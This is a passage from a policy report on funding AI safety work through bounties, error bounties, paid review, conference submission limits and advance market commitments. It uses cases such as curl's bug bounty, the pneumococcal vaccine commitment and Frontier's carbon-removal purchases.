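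| Expert panel | The AI developer's judges, using broad criteria | Anyone | $10,000 |
| Trusted testers | The developer, with a wide range of criteria | Invited researchers with extra access | $100,000 |

Rethink Priorities preferred the first design. It also needs the least expert judgment, because the organiser defines success before anyone submits.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that the entries gave OpenAI's researchers more examples of known problems but taught them nothing valuable. Reading each entry for ten minutes would have taken 250 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $37,500, nearly four times the $10,000 in prizes. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for a portfolio of examples pointing to one problem. That requirement would have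 deterred casual entrants in 2022, but an AI agent can now assemble the portfolio for them.

Rethink Priorities expected safety bounties to work less well than software bounties, because developers can patch a program faster than they can change a model's behavior. It thought that individual reports would rarely be worth much, and that the benefits were more likely to come from seeing which problems were common, finding talented testers and giving policymakers memorable examples. Companies could undermine that last benefit by making testers keep their findings private. Rethink Priorities also recommended reviewing the risks every year, since public testing could become more dangerous as AI improved.

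AI companies have since adopted the idea. According to SecurityWeek headlines, examples include an OpenAI bounty for abuse and safety risks and a Google AI bounty of up to $20,000.

### What AI-written reports did to software bounties

In the first five and a half years of curl's bounty, 73 of 477 reports described real vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs and 311 described neither. The team could dismiss most of the worthless ones in a few minutes. AI then turned such reports into long, well-argued documents that took real work to disprove.

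| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | 15% | Yes |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half, then more | Under 5% | Yes |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | No |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | Quality "way higher than ever before" | No |

If each report takes $225 of the curl team's time, checking costs $1,500 per confirmed vulnerability when 15% of reports are valid and $4,500, nearly four times the average reward, when 5% are. Most of the team were volunteers who might have had three hours a week for the project. The team stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026, after paying a little over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities.

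The curl maintainers also left HackerOne, the platform that had hosted the bounty, but *curl security moves again* (2026) calls leaving a mistake. They returned to taking reports through HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), worthless reports had nearly disappeared by April, although people were using AI for almost every report. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend.

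Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, mainly credits better AI tools for the change, as quoted in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. The end of the rewards may also have contributed, but the two came so close together at curl that nobody can separate their effects. The number of reports kept rising after curl stopped paying, so a bounty today may pay for many findings that people would have reported anyway.

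The better reports increased the curl team's workload. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg described credible reports arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. A credible report takes longer to assess than an obviously bad one, and someone then has to fix any vulnerability it identifies. One report a day, with 15% valid, means about 55 vulnerabilities a year, close to Stenberg's forecast of 50 and up from about 12 a year in recent years.

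Many useful reports also overstate the seriousness of the bug. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reviews 45 findings from an AI scanner. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining finding would have introduced the flaw it described. A team that wants to fix its bugs could use 41 of the 45 findings, but only five (11%) would count for a sponsor that pays only for vulnerabilities.

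The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026 because AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. This led Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, to pause its rewards, according to the project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

Elsewhere, invalid reports were still the main problem. Submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, explaining that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google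 has promised an update in early 2027.

The number of reports sent to curl's bounty rose sharply in 2025, but it changed little at comparable bounties run by Ruby, Node.js and Rails. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was rejecting only five or six reports a month, fewer than 10%, according to *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*. curl's maintainers could not explain why their bounty was affected more. A funder therefore can't predict how many bad entries a new alignment bounty will attract, and should decide before launch what would make it pause the bounty.

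### Deterring bad entries without losing good ones

The simplest response is to pay less per finding. SecurityWeek reports that Google has cut its rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser, some of them tenfold, after a surge in AI-driven reports. Google kept its top reward, for a chain of flaws that takes over the browser, at $250,000, and it still expects to pay more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. When findings take less work to produce, a lower price can buy the same number and makes unlikely guesses unprofitable. Researchers who still do slow work by hand lose the most.

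A refundable deposit discourages guesses without reducing the reward. The entrant pays to submit and gets the money back if the report is valid. Earlier calculations in which entrants covered the whole cost of checking assumed that they all had the same chance of success. In practice their chances differ, and a much smaller deposit may provide most of the benefit. The table shows the average profit per report for three kinds of entrant, assuming curl's average reward of $1,220 and a production cost of $5.

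| Chance that a report is valid | No deposit | $25 deposit | $225 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7 | −$18 | −$216 |
| 15% | $178 | $157 | −$13 |
| 50% | $605 | $593 | $493 |

The $225 deposit would cover the cost of checking, but it would drive away people as accurate as curl's average reporter before AI. The $25 deposit would drive away only the guessers. The funder would still pay for most of the checking, but would have far fewer reports to check.

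curl's maintainers considered a fee and decided against it. They expected trouble with international payments and chargebacks, and thought it would shut out some people with real findings. A deposit also makes the judges' mistakes more expensive for honest entrants, who lose both their reward and their money. The rules would have to say what happens to a report that is useful but ineligible. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports to curl described ordinary bugs, and people might stop sending those if it cost them $25 each time.

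Penalties for wrong answers work like a deposit that the organiser has to collect afterwards. First Proof could deduct points in its third batch because it knew who all the entrants were. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score after an invalid report, but curl found that this meant little to newcomers, who could open another account. Banned users could do the same. curl also threatened to publicly ridicule people for bad AI-written reports, which might well deter honest beginners who are unsure of a finding.

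Some programmes require a good record before a person can submit. Node.js received more than 30 reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, which was more than its team could handle. Node.js's *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) introduced a minimum reputation score, at first with an exception that let new researchers send a few reports. Node.js removed the exception in February, and newcomers now have to contact the team through a chat group. This is a fairly small obstacle while other programmes accept beginners, but if they all set the same threshold, nobody new could build up the required record. An alignment bounty would have this problem from the start, because few people have a record of finding flaws in alignment research.

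Requiring proof is more promising because it moves work from the judge to the entrant. curl has had no comparable trouble with proposed code changes, since about 200 automated jobs test each one and nobody needs to look at it until it passes. A bounty for alignment experiments could similarly require a script that reproduces the effect on a fresh model with new random seeds. This requirement excludes people who notice a real problem but can't demonstrate it, and it doesn't suit conceptual work.

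Proof requirements can also fail. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google began asking for stronger evidence in March 2026, such as a reproduction in its automated testing system. Google closed that part of the bounty anyway about six months later. A requirement saves the judges' time only if a machine can reject entries that don't meet it.

AI can also screen entries before people read them. HackerOne now sells this service, while Mozilla avoided it in 2025 for fear of rejecting real bugs. A screen that passes 90% of valid entries still rejects the other 10% before a person reads them, and unusual findings are probably the most at risk. Sponsors could let rejected entrants pay a small refundable deposit for a human reading. Screening for quality makes more sense than screening for AI authorship. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system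 built on human validation* argues that nobody can detect AI text reliably and that some of the best research now uses it.

### STOC's five-paper limit

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is testing several of these ideas. Its committee noticed that people could now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* limits each person to five submissions as an author for 2027. Authors also have to give their names and make their papers public, partly so that reviewers can use AI on them without breaching confidentiality.

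Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the work, and a paper without one counts as withdrawn. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC lists 1,665. The rules may have prevented an even larger increase, but submissions still roughly doubled. A limit of five papers restrains a few prolific authors but doesn't affect the growing number of people who submit one or two.

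ICLR, a large machine learning conference, limited each author to 20 papers for 2027, although fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. It also allowed each newcomer only one paper without a co-author qualified to review for the conference. Such papers had made up about 20% of submissions in 2026, and those that reached full review were accepted about half as often as papers by committee members. Submissions still tripled, to 60,000, by STOC's count.

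ICLR's organisers acknowledge that the newcomer rule will hurt some people, including junior researchers with a backlog of good papers and experts from other fields. Established researchers could also sell co-authorship, because adding their name to a newcomer's paper gets round the limit. A bounty with a limit per person would face the same problem, and would have to verify identities before accepting entries, not just before paying.

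STOC's video requirement may be more useful to a bounty than its limit. If each video takes five hours to prepare, 1,665 papers will require more than 8,000 hours of work, while reviewers can watch as few videos as they like. That is a large burden on honest authors, especially those who speak English poorly or present badly. A good talk doesn't show that a result is correct, but it does show that the speaker understands it, which matters to a funder that hopes to hire the winners or needs somebody to answer the judges' questions. A funder could reduce the burden by asking for a video only from entrants whose work has passed an automatic test.

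### Paying people to check

Funders can also spend more on checking. First Proof paid its graders for work that one of its organisers described to Scientific American as "painful, thankless". The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, plans to pay for every review. It proposed the following rates as a starting point:

| Part of the payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base | $100 plus $20 a page |
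| Excellent review | Double the base |
| Early review | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Public summary of the reviews, written by one reviewer | $300 |

An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early would earn $1,200, or $1,500 with the summary. The journal expects to spend about $3,000 per paper, which it considers reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. But $3,000 is two and a half times the cost of a full 48-hour run by Chen and colleagues' agents, so a journal that received mostly automated research would spend more checking papers than their authors spent producing them.

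A bonus for speed might encourage careless reviews. The proposed rates guard against this by paying more for quality. On a paper of that length, a reviewer earns $200 for saving two weeks and $500 for an excellent review. However, quality is a matter of opinion, so it is harder to assess than speed. The journal expects arguments about it, and worries that reviewers will suspect positive reviews earn more. Some government researchers and foreign students can't accept payment at all, so the journal plans to let reviewers direct the money to charity.

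There is some reason to doubt how much paying reviewers will achieve. When a medical journal offered reviewers $250, somewhat more of them completed a review, and they did so about a day sooner, but the reviews were not noticeably better. The Alignment Journal is offering much more. It also tried smaller payments, about $850 per paper, for a conference. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies, which suggests paying for the whole exchange.

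The Alignment Journal is now open and pays reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews. It lists four papers under review, which need nine reviewers in total, and has found three. This is a very small sample from a new journal, but it suggests that finding qualified people can be harder than paying them.

ResearchHub, a platform for scientific papers, runs paid review more like a prize. Under its *Peer Review Program Guidelines*, editors pay $150 for each of the two best reviews of a paper. A careful reviewer who comes third gets nothing. That may be acceptable where many people want to review, but guaranteed payment is better when experts are scarce.

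In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $15 million effort to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the total combines money with other resources, and that the foundation will choose recipients from proposals. This is push funding for verification, so recipients are paid whether they find an error or approve a proof, and they have no financial reason to favour either answer. Having the foundation choose them also puts some distance between the reviewers and the companies whose results they assess.

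The sum is more than 40 times the $345,000 it might cost to referee the uncertified results in OpenAI's October release. Some of the money will go to workshops and developing review standards, but money no longer seems to be the main limit on checking those results. Persuading enough mathematicians to spend time on them is harder.

### A bounty for finding errors

A funder could accept results after a light check and offer a bounty to anyone who finds a serious error in them, instead of paying reviewers for their time. The funder would publish a list of the results covered and the bounty for each kind of error, based on how much of the conclusion the error invalidates. A claimant would identify the faulty step and, where possible, supply a counterexample or code that shows the failure. The original researchers would have two weeks to reply. An independent referee would then decide, and the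 funder would publish the decision and correct the record.

Checking a claimed error should usually be quicker than checking a whole result. OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts on 7 October 2026, a day after releasing them, because of one sign mistake. Confirming such a mistake is much faster for someone who knows where it is than for someone who has to search for it. The price should depend on the error rather than on the number of papers it affects. Two of the three papers depended on the faulty work, so a bounty for each affected paper would have paid three times for one discovery.

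Suppose a funder has accepted 100 results, of which five contain a serious error. An AI review service charges $40 per paper, about what the Alignment Journal says a good AI review costs. Assume it finds half of the serious errors and raises a false alarm on a fifth of the sound papers. Reviewing all 100 papers would then produce, on average, 2.5 correct claims of serious error and 19 false ones.

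| | Experts check all 100 results | A bounty on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Items for experts to check | 100 | 21.5 |
| Cost at $300 each | $30,000 | $6,450 |
| Rewards | None | $4,000 |
| Serious errors found | Up to 5 | 2.5 |

A searcher spends $40 for a 2.5% chance of finding an error, so the reward must be at least $1,600 per error, which brings the total to $4,000. The bounty is much cheaper but misses half the errors. Only 12% of the claims would be right, slightly below the usual share for curl before AI.

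The funder could also run the same AI service on all 100 papers itself for $4,000, which is what the rewards would cost. As with renting agents to do research, the bounty is worth adding only if outsiders find errors that the funder's own tools miss. The people most likely to find such errors are researchers who try to build on a result and can't get it to work. They currently have little reason to report the failure instead of moving on.

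An error bounty also creates bad incentives. A researcher could put a subtle mistake in a winning entry and have a friend claim the reward. The funder can prevent this by holding back part of each prize and paying for errors out of it. If the funder holds back $10,000 of a $50,000 prize for six months, the friend can collect no more than the winner loses. But honest winners would have to wait for some of their money and could lose it over an innocent mistake. Reviewers might also notice an error before acceptance and save it for the bounty, so they should be ineligible for rewards on papers they have reviewed.

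Fuzzy research is harder to cover. Critics of a theory of deception may call an assumption an error when its authors consider it a reasonable choice. If the referee has to settle the dispute, the funder is again paying for expensive expert judgment. The bounty could be limited to errors that have an agreed test, such as a wrong calculation, a citation that doesn't support the claim or an experiment that fails when someone reruns it.

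Funders may also be too reassured when nobody reports an error. In the example, a paper that the AI service has searched without finding anything still has a 2.6% chance of containing a serious error, down from 5%. If the service misses most of the same errors as the agents that wrote the paper, and catches only a tenth of them, the chance is 4.5%. If nobody searched because the reward was too small, it is still 5%. A funder can estimate which case it is in by adding papers with known errors to the list, paying the usual reward for finding them, and counting how many of the errors are reported. It would have to reveal which papers it had planted before anybody built on them.

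## Advance market commitments

A prize or bounty pays for a result once. But some safety products, such as a device fitted to every server in a data centre, would do little good unless many were made. A prize for the best design might produce one working prototype that nobody manufactures. An advance market commitment pays for each unit that a customer buys, so the supplier has to develop the product, get it approved, manufacture it and find customers before it collects the full amount.

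### How the money moves

A company that has already paid to develop a vaccine and build a factory is in a weak bargaining position. An aid agency can push the price down towards the cost of making one more dose, which leaves nothing to repay the investment. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, call this the hold-up problem. A company that expects it will invest too little, or not at all. An advance market commitment settles part of the price before the company invests:

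1. Sponsors put money into a fund that they cannot use for anything else.
2. They publish a product specification, and an independent committee decides which products meet it.
3. A supplier promises to deliver a certain quantity each year at or below a maximum price. In return, it reserves a share of the fund.
4. Customers order the product and pay part of the price. The fund tops up the price of the first units sold.
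5. Once the supplier has used up its share of the fund, it keeps selling at the capped price until the contract ends.

If no customer wants the product, the fund pays nothing, even if the product meets the specification.

The largest test so far was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a leading cause of severe pneumonia. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran it and set the terms. A supplier that sold everything it had promised at the maximum price would receive

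revenue = *pqN* + *F* × (*q* ÷ *Q*)

Here *p* is the capped price ($3.50), *q* is the number of doses the supplier promises each year, *N* is the length of the contract in years (ten), *F* is the fund ($1.5 billion) and *Q* is the total number of doses needed each year (200 million).

In March 2010 the drug company GSK promised to supply 30 million doses a year, according to Gavi's list of contracts. Over ten years, ordinary sales at $3.50 a dose would bring in $1.05 billion. GSK's share of the $1.5 billion fund was 30/200, or $225 million, which brought the total to $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose. The top-up was another $3.50 a dose, so GSK's share was enough to cover about 64 million of the 300 million doses.

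In the final design, a supplier that promised twice as many doses received twice as much of the fund. The original plan would instead have paid a top-up on every dose until the money ran out. Ignoring interest, a sole supplier making 30 million doses a year would have emptied the fund in about 14 years. With twice the capacity, it would have collected the same $1.5 billion in seven years. If the unspent money earned interest, the supplier would have gained nothing from the larger factory. Kremer and colleagues prove that such a fund would not increase a monopolist's capacity at all.

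### What the vaccine commitment achieved

Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion in 2007. By 2018 the vaccine reached nearly half of young children in the 73 eligible countries, a higher rate than in the rest of the world. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), a review of the theory and the pilot, reports an estimate that vaccination had saved 700,000 lives. At the programme's first prices, vaccination cost only $83 per year of healthy life saved.

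Those figures are for the vaccine, which some children would have received without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no valid way to know how many. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

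A comparison with one vaccine is weak evidence, and the three economists who made it had helped design the scheme. But Gavi's final evaluation, which used three other vaccines for comparison, also concluded that the commitment had probably raised coverage. It added that demand might well have been high without the commitment, because the disease was so common. It found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on new vaccines.

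That last finding is unsurprising, because one pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000 and others were in late trials. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) makes the main criticisms in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020). It objects that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK and that the designers set the price without knowing what the vaccine cost to make. Supply also fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. MSF blames early forecasts that were too low, whereas Gavi's evaluation describes the forecasts as too optimistic. Either way, a funder that promises to buy a fixed quantity has to predict demand years ahead.

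Kremer and colleagues answer that the right benchmark for the price is the lowest one at which a company would take part, which the funder doesn't know, rather than the manufacturing cost. They argue that the deaths caused by losing a supplier would be a far greater loss than the money wasted by overpaying. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if the lower price had only a 4% chance of driving the companies away, although the 4% figure depends heavily on how else the savings could be used. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both later kept supplying at $2.90.

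Competition between suppliers arrived late. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that the Serum Institute of India signed a contract for a cheaper vaccine in June 2020, and that donors moved the remaining money to a COVID-19 fund two days later. A company hoping to become the fourth supplier would have had good reason to doubt a similar promise from donors.

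### Products that nobody has developed yet

The pneumococcal vaccine was what Kremer and colleagues call a technologically close product. Most of the research was finished, so the commitment was mainly needed to give companies a reason to build factories. For a distant product, such as the malaria vaccine that the idea's inventors had in mind, a commitment also has to pay for the research.

The size of the fund follows from the supplier's profit. Suppose research and development cost *R*, and the supplier could earn π from ordinary sales after paying for production. The supplier and the funder also bargain over the price, and the supplier keeps a share β of whatever they gain by trading, including the fund. Its profit is π + β*F* − *R*, so it will invest only if the fund is at least

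*F* = (*R* − π) ÷ β

If *R* is $40 million, π is $10 million and the supplier keeps half the gains, the fund has to be $60 million. A simple top-up of this kind would get the product invented but would not increase capacity.

Distant products are also hard to specify. A product might meet every written requirement and still be useless, because nobody anticipated how it would fail. Kremer and colleagues therefore rely on the customer's payment as a "kill switch", since even a small charge gives a health ministry a reason to refuse a vaccine that doesn't help. The funder cannot provide this check itself, because once the money is locked in a fund that can only pay for this product, the funder and the supplier can both gain by approving a useless product and dividing the money.

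There is little experience with advance market commitments for products that are far from being developed. In 2022 Rethink Priorities found that nobody had tested one as a way to encourage research. One possible exception is the American government's promise to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine while much of the development work remained. But Pfizer could also expect to sell that vaccine in rich countries, so its decision is weak evidence of how companies would respond if a product had no other market.

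### Paying for tons of carbon nobody can see

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, has promised to pay companies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It started in 2022 with $925 million, when the world had spent only $30 million on carbon removal, according to *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that new funding raised the total to $1.8 billion, with Google and Anthropic among the buyers.

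Frontier combines push and pull funding. It pays roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million up front for early projects and offers more mature companies $10 million to $50 million, paid as they deliver. The larger contracts made up $254 million of the $264 million it committed in 2025, according to Frontier's annual update.

In October 2026, Frontier's public dashboard, *Progress*, listed contracts for about 1.84 million tons, worth $679 million, or $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%. They may never deliver some of the rest, but under the larger contracts Frontier owes nothing for undelivered tons.

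A buyer of carbon removal has to know whether each delivered ton was really removed, but unlike a vaccine buyer, it receives nothing it can count or weigh. In a $31.3 million deal, the company Planetary will add alkaline minerals to seawater so that the ocean absorbs more carbon dioxide. The gas enters the water over a wide area, so someone has to estimate the amount from measurements and models. Frontier (2025) gave Planetary's methods for measuring and verifying removal as a reason for choosing it.

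The buyer's judgment gives less protection in carbon removal than it did for vaccines. A health ministry loses out if a vaccine doesn't work. A company that buys carbon removal to meet a climate target can report the same progress whether the count of carbon removed is right or too high, unless an outsider exposes the error. Frontier acknowledged in August 2026 that badly designed biomass projects had raised legitimate concerns about overstated benefits. Frontier's buyers have to pay for expert scrutiny because the market does not supply it.

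Frontier also calls future demand the major question. It expects its next 10 to 15 large contracts to last eight to ten years, and ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments* reports that it will favour projects that can credibly explain how government policy will cover the cost afterwards. An advance commitment can pay for the years before a market exists, but in this case governments will probably have to create the market.

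### What a funder could buy in quantity for alignment

Four kinds of safety product might suit an advance market commitment. Suppliers and buyers have not agreed on a specification for any of them, so the entries below are suggestions.

| Product | Likely buyer | Possible specification | What checking involves | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that let a data centre run models but not train them | Governments, or data-centre owners under a legal duty | Blocks training, barely slows ordinary use and shows signs of tampering | A long attack on the design, then spot checks of installed units | No law creates demand, or owners find a way round the device |
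| Independent audits of AI models | Governments or insurers | Tests to run, access to the model and a public report | Repeating some audits and planting known flaws | Auditors learn to be lenient |
| Formally verified software components | Companies that run AI agents | A machine-checked proof of a stated property, at an acceptable speed | A little computing, plus an expert reading of each formal statement | The proof covers the wrong property, or nobody installs the component |
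| Maintained test suites | AI developers and public testing bodies | New hidden questions every year, with a limit on wrong answers | Reading a sample and looking for leaks | Scores stop reflecting real behaviour |

How much the funder spends on checking depends on whether the units are identical. If approving a design costs *A*, inspecting one unit costs *b* and the funder buys *q* units, then

checking cost per unit = *A* ÷ *q* + *b*

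Suppose ten experts each spend 2,000 hours over a year trying to defeat a data-centre device. At $150 an hour, that costs $3 million, or $30 per device when spread over 100,000 devices. Inspecting one in every hundred installed devices for two hours adds $3 per device. The cost of checking audits can't be spread in this way, because every model and every audit is new. If an audit takes 400 hours and costs $60,000, and the funder repeats one in ten, checking adds an average of $6,000 per audit, however many audits the funder buys.

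The devices therefore have the strongest case on verification but the weakest on demand, because a data-centre owner has no commercial reason to buy something that stops its chips from training models. Demand would have to come from a law, or from an agreement between countries that wanted to check one another's compliance. The devices are also harder to specify than they seem, because much of reinforcement learning, a standard method for training AI agents, consists of running the model to generate attempts, which a device could easily misclassify as ordinary use.

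Demand for audits may be growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place independent evaluators inside frontier AI companies. However, an AI developer is the wrong customer because it might prefer the auditor least likely to find anything, so its willingness to pay would not indicate a good audit. An insurer that must cover the damage, or a government that must decide whether to allow a release, would have more reason to want a strict audit. The auditor should earn the same fee whatever it finds.

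For software, the funder would buy many different components rather than many copies of one, because a single copy can serve everyone. It might offer $20,000 for each of 50 components that AI companies use to confine their agents. If an expert took eight hours to confirm that a formal statement had the intended meaning, checking would cost $1,200 per component, regardless of the proof's length. To keep the market test, the funder could withhold half the payment until an outside company had used the component for six months.

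Test suites become less useful over time, so they are good candidates for repeated purchase. Developers train on leaked questions, and newer models can reverse a result within weeks, as they did after the Inverse Scaling Prize. A grant could pay for the first version, and an advance commitment could pay for, say, five annual updates. Reading a sample of the test items would catch wrong answers with little effort, but researchers would need separate experiments to find out whether the test still predicted how models behave in use.

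### Results that are needed only once

Paying per unit does not suit a theorem about when a program can be defended against backdoors. Once one person proves it, everybody can use it, and there is no factory to build or supply to guarantee. The same is true of an explanation of why a training method causes deception. A funder who paid per unit would have to count something else, such as citations or downloads, which agents could easily inflate. A prize avoids this by paying a single sum.

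Kremer and colleagues show that the funder does better to offer no top-up when the product already exists and capacity is nearly free, as it is for software and other products that cost almost nothing to copy. Little investment then remains exposed to hold-up.

A prize can still include a market test. A funder could pay half of a $100,000 prize when a method passes a held-out test and the other half when a developer adopts it in a production model. Wen and colleagues' best weak-to-strong method, which gave no clear gain on Anthropic's production model, would probably have earned only the first half. But developers also have commercial reasons for adopting methods, and may ignore a useful one that makes their model slower.

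### Proposals for AI safety, and Britain's purchase of chips

Proposals for advance commitments on safety are at a very early stage. Delaney considers computing hardware the most promising area for safety prizes, because engineers can specify in detail what they need. Delaney suggests a commitment to buy a set number of the inference-only devices described above, which can only run models that have already been trained, or a prize for a working prototype that meets cost and quality targets. The suggestion builds on an argument by the AI Futures Project, a research group, for converting data centres to inference-only use. Delaney discusses the idea in one short passage and names no price, quantity or buyer.

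Interest in "AI safety credits" is even less developed. In a comment under *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, one reader mentions a group considering a commitment to buy such credits and invites others to join. The comment does not define a credit. If the credits are modeled on carbon credits, whose buyers agree on the ton as a unit, the group will need a unit of safety that different suppliers can deliver and an outsider can measure.

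Britain has made a commitment of this kind for AI hardware, though for performance rather than safety. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June, set aside £150 million for new chips that run AI models, up from £100 million in an earlier announcement. The main requirement is that the chips outperform the best existing hardware, according to the government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. In December the government awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to its *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026).

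| | Pneumococcal vaccine | Frontier | British AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money committed | $1.5 billion | $1.8 billion | £150 million |
| Who uses the product | Children in poorer countries | Nobody directly | Researchers and public bodies |
| Main test | Medical approval and a product profile | Estimates of carbon removed | Speed and efficiency on real tasks |
| Main doubt | How much would have happened anyway | Whether the tons are real and demand will last | Whether the companies needed the order |

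Chips are much easier to judge than carbon removal or safety, because researchers who use them will soon notice if they are slow. The government is also paying for a laboratory where companies can test their hardware on realistic tasks before trying to sell it. This is push funding for verification, and a safety commitment could do the same by paying for a shared team of attackers or a collection of models with planted flaws.

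In other respects the chip purchase is closer to an early order than to the vaccine scheme. The announcements mention no capped price for later customers. The government is both the sponsor and the buyer, and a public investment fund holds stakes in Fractile and OLIX, so the state has some interest in their chips succeeding. Private investors were already keen, and Fractile raised £165 million in May, before the award.

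Kremer and colleagues predicted that politics would favour products close to market, because companies with such products can lobby for them and politicians want results while they are in office. The chip contracts fit that pattern. The plan's funding for hardware security, which is closer to safety, is an £18 million research programme with no commitment to buy anything. A UK government (2026) notice also describes a new Centre for AI Measurement, which would support the creation of testing tools and help companies develop audit products. The Centre could become a customer for test suites, but supporting their development does not commit it to buying them.

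### What cheap research changes

If AI agents make research much cheaper, a commitment for a distant product needs a smaller fund. The fund can shrink by more than research costs fall. In the formula *F* = (*R* − π) ÷ β, if the supplier keeps half the gains, the fund can be $2 smaller for every $1 the supplier saves. But *R* also includes the cost of getting the product approved. The examples below list research and approval costs separately, and assume that AI cuts the research cost by 90% and changes nothing else.

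| | Research | Certification | Profit from ordinary sales | Fund needed now | Fund needed with cheap research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly research | $30 million | $10 million | $10 million | $60 million | $6 million |
| Mostly certification | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million | $60 million | $42 million |
| Mostly certification, no ordinary sales | $10 million | $30 million | Nothing | $80 million | $62 million |

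Cheap research nearly eliminates the subsidy in the first row but reduces it by less than a quarter in the last. A data-centre device probably belongs in the last row, because a design is of little use until determined attackers have failed to break it, and nobody would buy the device without a subsidy or a legal duty. AI may also make those attacks cheaper, but a funder would then need evidence that the automated attackers were as good as human ones.

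The vaccine and carbon cases support the same conclusion. A pneumococcal vaccine had existed for seven years when donors made their pledge, but poorer countries had almost no access to it because of its price. These countries needed a $1.5 billion fund even though the most important research was finished. Frontier's suppliers already know several ways to remove carbon, but they have delivered only a twentieth of what they sold, and Frontier is unsure who will buy the rest of what they could produce.

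When research is cheap, one advantage of commitments over bounties is that a funder could require suppliers to pay for certification, as drug companies pay for their own clinical trials. Someone who can generate a design for $5 will not submit 200 of them if each costs $3 million to certify. The fund then has to be large enough to cover every supplier's certification costs. With two suppliers, the attacks on the device would cost $6 million instead of $3 million. The second supplier might be worth the extra $3 million if it brought the price down, but Kremer and colleagues warn that reserving money for later entrants weakens the incentive to develop a distant product first.

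Demand is the easiest of these obstacles to investigate. Before raising any money, a sponsor could ask governments, insurers or data-centre owners to sign conditional orders stating how many devices they would buy and what they would pay themselves. If nobody will sign, even for a device that works perfectly, the sponsor should spend its money on a prototype or on making the case for a law that would require one.

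## Government challenge funds and prize competitions

Governments use the word "challenge" for both push funding, which pays for proposed research, and pull funding, which pays for results. In March 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, opened a Challenge Fund, a push program that awarded grants to selected research proposals. That August, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), an American military research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a pull program that paid millions of dollars to the teams whose software scored highest.

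The quickest way to tell a challenge fund from a prize competition is to check the rules for what people submit and what they have to do to get paid.

| Programme | What people submit | What they are paid for | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI Challenge Fund | A proposal | Doing the work and reporting on it | £50,000 to £200,000 per project |
| Alignment Project, also run by AISI | A proposal | Carrying out the agreed project | £50,000 to £1 million per project |
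| AI Cyber Challenge | A working system | Its performance | $29.5 million in total |

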